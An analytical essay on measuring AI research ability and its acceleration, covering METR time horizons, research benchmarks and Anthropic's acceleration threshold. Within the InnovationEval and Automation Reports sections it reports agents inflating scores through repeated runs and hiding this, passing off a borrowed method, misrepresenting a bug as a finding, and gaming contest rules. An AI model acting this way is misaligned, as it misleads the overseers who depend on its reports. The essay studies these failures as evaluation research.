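The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because when all the human times are off by the same factor, all the horizons are too. The line on the graph then moves up or down without changing its slope. Only an error whose factor varies with task length can change the trend. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If human times are right for one-hour tasks but half the true value for 16-hour tasks, a measured rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 16 is really a rise from 1 to 32. That is five doublings instead of four, so a four-month doubling time becomes 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data and asked METR to supply it.

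Even random errors in the human times can inflate the horizons of the best models. They weaken the measured relationship between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) estimated in March that this inflates leading models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0 to 60%. Fixing a separate modelling mistake had just lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

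These errors are sizeable if the exact number matters, but small compared with the growth in time horizons. At four months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals less than five months of progress.

### Running out of tasks

The uncertainty grows as models approach the limit of the task set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set has few very long tasks, and METR more often has to guess how long they take humans. When a model passes nearly every task, its results also give little information about the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%.

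Adding longer tasks would help, but people have to complete them to measure how long they take. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human work in the original study, and could easily cost over a million dollars at specialists' rates. If half the attempts failed, METR would need twice as many to get the same number of timings. A task that takes a month of work also takes at least a month to time, and the horizon might grow by a fifth during that month.

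Kinniment and colleagues added tasks in their November 2026 update, and in its title they described AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse at work that called for judgement, such as designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments, than at coding.

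Human times can be estimated without timing people on every task. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers each task's difficulty from which models pass it, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks on which people have been timed. Difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, a strong relationship. The same conversion provides estimated human times for other benchmarks, such as MLE-bench. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but it's partly circular. A task that people find easy and models find hard would get a long estimated human time, which hides the kind of difference that a comparison with humans should reveal.

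It also assumes that the relationship holds for tasks longer than anyone has timed, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that. The 228 tasks they analysed go up to about 30 hours, and the relationship could flatten again or steepen beyond that. Forecasts have a similar problem. The blog post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's results. All four fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

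### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a different objection, arguing that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work contradict the METR trend. Naam estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam converted the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores rather than measuring it directly on METR's tasks, and it describes the best model from any company. When Naam compares each company's own models with its internal data, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

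Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, says that AI is automating some components of AI research while humans remain involved, which at least fits with short unsupervised horizons. OpenAI's figures allow a closer check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention:

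| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can estimate rough horizons from these numbers with METR's formula if we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The 80% horizon is 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, close to Naam's 12. But the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, which isn't far from METR's growth rate. We can't tell from two data points whether the curve fits, and the 80% figures rely on extrapolating a long way below two hours. Still, the same records can support either a horizon of about 12 minutes that is hardly growing or one of about two hours that doubles every five months, depending on the success rate one picks.

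The difference in level still needs explaining. The natural reply to Naam is that OpenAI and METR use different tasks and count success differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that an AI classifier decides whether an agent succeeded, that the human times are estimates, and that the results exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and at least one person completed each of the original ones. Researchers at work have no guarantee that what they ask an agent to do is possible.

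Impossible tasks (an objection that Naam also takes up) have a surprisingly large effect on 80% horizons. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with its 4-hour horizon, gets a mix in which some tasks of every length are impossible:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 2.6 hours | 10 minutes |
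| 20% or more | 2.2 hours or less | none |

If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon therefore shrinks by a factor of five, while its 50% horizon shrinks by about a third. Misunderstood requests or classifier mistakes could have a similar effect. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common any of these problems are, so the table shows only that a modest number of them could produce a large gap between the two horizons.

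The type of task matters at least as much. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code (the software that runs a finished model for users). If both kinds of task took people equally long and β is 0.6, this difference is equivalent to a sixteenfold difference in task length. One company's agents can have very different time horizons for different parts of the same job.

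A time horizon also depends on whose completion times it uses. Kwa and colleagues tried their method on issues from METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. METR bases its horizons on the times of people without such inside knowledge. If OpenAI's estimates describe staff who know the code, its 12 minutes would correspond to 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models on that scale, so familiarity with the code alone could account for much of the gap.

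The internal data therefore don't refute the trend, but Naam is right that a long horizon doesn't guarantee an agent can work without help. An agent with a horizon of many hours on tidy, checkable tasks may still need help with half of the three-hour jobs that researchers give it. In the six months before September, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of their tasks.

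The internal growth rate is harder to interpret than METR's because the tasks keep changing. OpenAI's researchers now give agents longer and higher-level work than they did at the start of the year. If the new tasks are harder than others with the same estimated human time, the success rates understate how much the agents have improved. If researchers have learned which tasks to avoid delegating, the rates overstate the improvement. Rerunning October's agents on a random sample of March's tasks would separate the effect of better agents from the effect of different tasks.

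## What do these benchmarks leave out?

Nearly all the measurements described so far rely on tasks with a clear goal and a fixed way to score the result. Someone has to do a good deal of research before such a task can exist. Suppose a researcher notices that a chatbot gives worse answers late in long conversations. A benchmark built on this observation might contain 500 long conversations, with agents given the task of raising the share of correct answers in the last ten messages. By then, a person has already made several of the hardest decisions.

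### Four decisions that a fixed metric removes

The researcher had to decide whether a problem that might affect only a few users was worth a month of work. In a benchmark, the designers choose the question themselves, because test code can compare two answers to the same question but has no common scale for answers to different questions. The value of a question may also take years to become clear, and a benchmark run has to be scored when it ends.

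They also choose the evidence. The chatbot might be losing track of earlier messages, or people might ask harder questions later on. Asking the late questions at the start of a new conversation would help separate these explanations. But a scoring program runs only the measurement its author wrote, so the agent never has to think of this check. If agents could choose their own evidence, a program that recorded only whether the evidence supported the conclusion would reward agents that picked an easy test.

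It is also hard to know when an approach has failed. If three attempted fixes make no difference, the idea may be wrong, the code may contain a bug, or the test may be too small to detect an improvement. Benchmark tasks usually come with quick feedback and a known solution, which removes much of this doubt. Scoring the final result also gives no credit for a decision to abandon an approach. To reward that decision, a grader would have to know what would have happened if the agent had continued.

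Finally, someone has to judge whether the result matters. An increase in accuracy from 71% to 74% is worth little if the fix makes the chatbot twice as slow, or if another team published it last year. No test file contains this information because it depends on other people's work and needs. On MLS-Bench, for instance, judging novelty required expert readers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an agent can't reach decisions like these by making small changes and keeping whatever raises a score. They concede that they don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving things that already have a metric, their point matters less, because the benchmarks cover most of what counts.

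### Cheap ways to put the decisions back

Researchers have tested some of the missing parts separately. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list idea generation and peer review among the six targets of automated research evaluations. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares an AI system's decisions, stage by stage, with those behind papers that a leading conference selected for talks. This comparison covers the early decisions but, like EXP-Bench, marks down sound choices that differ from the original researchers'.

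Another option is to let an agent write a whole paper and submit it to a conference. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, did this with three papers by its AI Scientist system, and one of them scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop. But conference reviewing is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers also cost little to produce, so a developer can submit many. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to report the rejections.

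*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) uses an AI model as the reviewer, with instructions based on NeurIPS's guidelines. This relieves human reviewers of the work, but it leaves another AI model to judge what matters.

Three studies from the second half of 2026 rely on people who examined the work closely. Two come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluation | Epoch Automation Reports |
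|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | Epoch AI | Authors of an unpublished paper | Epoch AI, though some tasks involve planning research |
| Who chooses the evidence? | Mostly Epoch AI, which sets the main metrics | The agent | Depends on the task |
| Who decides when to change course? | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Who judges the result? | Scoring code, then researchers who check the work | The paper's authors | People with a rubric |

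### Inventing a training method

In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers published in January 2026 and that the tested models had never seen.

When developers train a model on programming tasks, they often give it little more than a pass or a fail for each attempt. SDPO uses richer feedback, such as an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the same model, now given the error message, recalculates how likely it would be to write each part of its original attempt. Training then moves the model towards these revised probabilities, so the model acts as its own teacher and doesn't need to generate a second attempt.

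Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. But the method made training much slower, and part of the gain fell outside the scope of the task. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the gain within scope, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

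Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs. Even with a fixed metric, people had to read the work to find this out. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained the new mechanisms at length, although these had very little effect.

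A single target method provides little evidence, and this one was probably hard to match. Epoch AI picked a method that had already succeeded, while most human attempts to invent a training method presumably produce nothing as good. If one human team in 20 would match SDPO under the same conditions, two agents as capable as those teams would both fail about 90% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested that version, the result understates what Anthropic's models could do.

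But bad luck in finding an idea can't explain the results of models that already had it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result. Fable 5.1's attempt shows that a model can give up on an approach that works, since a few bad results from a faulty implementation can look the same as results from a bad idea.

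### Grading by people who had answered the same question

Kirgis and colleagues removed the metric as well, in what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent a research question from each of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public, working with the papers' authors. One question was whether changing a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can control separate personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when the model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

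The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for GPUs, and full internet access. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the conference's scale, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agent's personality paper got a 2 and its alarm paper got a 1.

The engineering went better than expected. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, apart from a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

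Both projects ran into trouble after that. In the personality project, the agent planned 36 to 48 hours of work on three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours because the first method had shown some positive results. In the alarm project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, relying almost entirely on datasets with artificial changes. It then argued that the kind of alarm it was looking for could not exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent still had more than 100 hours left, but never changed direction.

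The agents received feedback from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. We can't tell how good this reviewer was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. A more lenient AI reviewer from Stanford recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that the Stanford reviewer can't be trusted on its own.

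Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. When the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had inflated its results in InnovationEval, the model registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. One possible reason for the change in behavior is that InnovationEval gave the agent a number to increase, but the two set-ups also differed in many other ways.

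#### Objections to the shadow evaluation

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that estimate was right, both papers would be rejected about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). NeurIPS also rejects most papers written by humans. Both scores were well below the threshold, and the same mistakes appeared in both projects, which is stronger evidence than the rejections alone.

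The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote in a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper". This suggests that Africa was comparing the agent's approach with his own team's, as critics might fear. The comparison may have lowered the agent's score by a point or so, but it probably didn't change the outcome. The AI reviewer found many of the same faults, and both papers were over the nine-page limit, which was enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

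Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, has a different criticism. In a *Nature* news story published in Chinese by Huxiu as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Lu argues that a more restrictive scaffold would easily fix some of the problems. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol partly addresses this, because it used Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and most of the failures happened again. The budgeting failure took a new form. The Opus agents had left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, whereas Sol used it all in just over two days, with little left for writing the paper. After early trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example.

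Lu is probably right about some of the failures. The scaffold told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let a subagent (a helper the main agent starts) waive the rule. A strict rule would have kept the personality agent exploring for longer, but then the people who wrote the rule would be deciding when to stop. That is reasonable for a company that wants useful results, but less so in a test of whether an agent can run a project alone.

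Neither version of the test covers the choice of question, which the authors made before the agent started.

### Holding AI to an employee's standard

The Epoch Automation Reports cover more ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks based on work at Epoch AI, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders check each result by hand against a rubric of what Epoch AI expects from its employees. A score of 100% means it would be fine to hand the task over to the model.

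*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

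In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed the mistake.

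Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A self-improving agent with this bias could keep its own draft and throw away a better one. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce models' bias toward their own output and sometimes made it worse.

It may seem odd that a model can average 82% without completing a single task. But completing a task means meeting every item in its rubric. Suppose each rubric has 20 items, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

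| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Under these assumptions, going from 65% to 82% barely changes the number of finished tasks, while going from 82% to 95% has a large effect. Useful automation could therefore arrive quite suddenly after a long period of partial success. But Hong and colleagues point out the models may be meeting the easier items first, in which case the last few could take much longer than one would expect from the table.

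These are also the standards of a single employer. A cluttered chart that fails at Epoch AI might be acceptable elsewhere, and people may judge software harshly when it could take over their own work. Epoch AI's willingness to hand over tasks that models do well is some evidence against such harshness. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

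### A lasting gap or a lag?

For practical work, the evidence mostly points to a lag. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Fable 5 set the new record, scoring almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 (8.3%), the main model in the shadow evaluation, so that evaluation's scores may already be out of date.

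The results in the Automation Reports are more mixed. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's gained none. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers later averages, which is a form of evaluator drift, but removing one task has little effect. Adding a perfect score to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to only 68%.

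There is less evidence about judgement and originality. In a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor changes to a known method, such as shortening the training schedule. Fable introduced new ideas, according to the blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. This looks like progress in originality, but the contest had a fixed metric, and Fable was also the best at gaming the rules, as the post's title indicates.

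The shadow evaluation shows some improvement where there is no metric. Opus 4.8 wrote much better literature reviews when it could reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol found a dataset with real changes to test its alarm on, while Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But Sol still ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions and made no new contribution.

InnovationEval is hard to repeat with newer models because they have probably read the answer. Each generation of models needs a target that people have only just discovered, so a higher score could mean either that the models have improved or that the new target is easier.

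## Can AI's effect on the speed of AI research be measured inside a company?

If AI helps with AI research, a company that uses it should make progress faster. Looking for this speed-up doesn't require tests that resemble research, which have become less informative. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated by then, meaning its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them.

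The pace can also change long before AI is able to replace a researcher. METR (2026) made this point in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. It also thought the survey was weak evidence, with a small sample and coarse answer options, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. (METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.)

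### From test scores to a speed-up

Measuring the pace starts with a capability index, because no single benchmark suits both old and new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests. If models A and B took one benchmark, and B and C took another, the method can place A and C on the same scale even though they share no test. Anthropic's own version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few tests link it to the public data, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

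The next step is to fit a line with one bend to the scores over time. If the line rises by *b* points a year before the bend and by *b + c* points a year after it, then:

acceleration = (b + c) / b

A hypothetical index of AI progress that used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19 is rising 1.9 times as fast. Progress itself is 1.9 times as fast only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If the newest benchmarks stretched the top of the scale by a fifth, steady progress would appear to be 1.2 times as fast as before.

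Finally, if AI capabilities start to improve faster, someone has to work out why, because the acceleration doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which use a technique invented by people: they work through a problem at length before they answer.

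### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment that tries to trace Anthropic's test scores to a cause. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw results for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to the models or to internal systems.

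METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covers only well-specified tasks. The work that models did worst in the shadow evaluation, such as choosing evidence and deciding when to change direction, may not have sped up nearly as much.

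The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. AI may also speed up research more at Anthropic than elsewhere, in which case both figures could be right. Pooling the companies doesn't give a neutral check either, because a combined trend can accelerate when none of its parts does. The blog post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

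### A steeper line or a single jump?

Looking only at public models, one could instead argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Such a jump might come from training an unusually large model, which a company can't repeat every few months.

Fitting a bent line can't easily distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. Suppose the index kept rising by 10 points a year, but also jumped by eight points halfway through the past year. A line that starts at the end of the old trend and is fitted to the past year's scores would rise by 19 points a year, an apparent speedup to 1.9 times the old pace. After a second year at the old pace, the same calculation over both years would give 1.6 times.

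More recent data should therefore help, and METR had some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the single jump because they continue the steeper line. Including recent internal releases raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is decent evidence against the jump if the chart dates old and new models in the same way. If it dated old models by their public release and new ones by when they were ready inside the company, the recent points would be too far left, making the line too steep.

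### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't see most of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted evidence. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cited no decisive evidence for crediting AI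 with the acceleration.

Publishing everything might not settle the question, because much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which is one reason to take its judgement seriously.

If the causes of an acceleration multiply each other's effects, AI's part is the total acceleration raised to the power of AI's share. METR's central figures are a twofold acceleration with an 80% share due to AI, so AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

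| Total acceleration | Speed-up from AI if its share is 50% | If its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 from METR's estimates. They conclude that AI research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid automation, and all of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Several other forecasters shortened their timelines that week, but their agreement adds little evidence because they were all reacting to the same partly hidden report.

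### Assigning AI at random

An experiment can separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. If a coin toss decides who gets which model, better hardware or a colleague's new idea should help both groups equally.

The obvious experiment compares people who have AI with people who don't. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. When it tried again with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think this made the measured benefit too small. For example, if AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast, and everyone in the faster half refuses to join, the trial will measure a speed-up of 1.2 times. METR had also cut the pay from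 $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure working time for people who ran several agents at once.

METR's pilot of 30 November avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. People working on a fine-tuning script were 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with the older Opus 4.6. METR could repeat this with each new model. If people were 1.5 times as fast with the next model as with Fable 5 on the same task, they would be about 2.7 times as fast as with Opus 4.6, and nobody would have had to work without AI. The combined estimate would become unreliable if newer models had seen the task in training, or if there were little room left to improve the script.

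The trial's 1.8 compares how quickly people reach the same result with two models, whereas METR's 1.9 for Anthropic compares how quickly an index rose in two periods, so the 1.8 does not confirm the 1.9. If 30% of a researcher's time goes on work like the script and the rest is unchanged, a speed-up of 1.8 on that part makes the whole job only 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/1.8) = 1.15 times as fast. The trial also counted active human time, so it leaves out hours in which people wait for experiments to finish.

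AI also changes what people choose to work on. A researcher with a strong coding agent may build tools that weren't worth building before. METR therefore distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work, and shows that these can differ substantially. A trial on a fixed task measures only the benefit on that task. To learn more about the effect on a whole company, Anthropic could give a new model to half its teams, chosen at random, a month before the others. Ideas and code would spread between the teams and shrink the measured difference, but the comparison would still be better evidence than a trend.

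### A threshold at twice the old pace

These estimates have consequences because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

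In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

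The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose an index rose at 6 points a year for six months, then at 12 points a year for 13 months, and now rises at 19. The current pace is 1.9 times the average of the earlier period, but only 1.6 times that period's fastest sustained rate, which is the baseline in the policy. A comparison with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 could therefore overstate how close Anthropic is to its threshold.

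Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, interpreted the published figures as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had said in a securities filing that it might be about to cross it. In an amended filing on 10 November, it declared the threshold met, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

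The policy allows this, and acting on a forecast makes sense if waiting for proof would leave too little time to prepare. But it means the declaration doesn't confirm METR's estimate. Anthropic could have declared the threshold met at a measured acceleration of 1.5 if it expected the next model to raise the figure above 2.

### Claude's rating of Claude's work

Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, which seems like a more direct measure of automation. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the February figure at under 1%. But Claude models supplied the ratings behind these figures, so Claude was evaluating its own contribution.

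Even modest errors by the AI judge would affect the reported share. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of the work that Claude led, but also credits Claude with 10% of the work that people led. If Claude actually led 20% of the work, the reported share would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

The February share, below 1%, is a partial check on this, because a judge that always credited Claude with 10% of people's work would have reported a higher figure. If the same judge rated both months, such errors must have been rare in February. They could have become more common as Claude took part in more of the work and it became harder to tell who had led. If a newer model rated the August work, some of the rise could be evaluator drift.

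Researchers could check Claude's answers against human ratings by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing those answers. A sample of 400 items would be enough to estimate the share to within about four percentage points. People may take too much or too little credit for their own work, so raters who weren't involved in it would help. The check is worth the effort because forecasters already use the figures. In an analysis that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated them and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

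### What would a doubling imply?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods. If compute supplied half of the old progress and its growth hasn't changed, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If compute supplied a third, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

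Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times as much progress requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour, with a lot of uncertainty.

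The estimate that labour must grow four- to ninefold depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour has a weight of 0.7, the range becomes 2.7 to 4.8, and with a weight of 0.3 it becomes 10 to 39. The estimate also depends on the size of the acceleration. If the acceleration is the 1.4 for all developers, and compute supplied half of the old progress, methods need to improve 1.8 times as fast. With equal weights, labour then has to grow only about threefold.

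Cotra notes that a factor of ten is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift Anthropic staff informally report. But self-reports are weak support. METR's May review warned that people find it hard to give calibrated estimates of uplift, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold gain.

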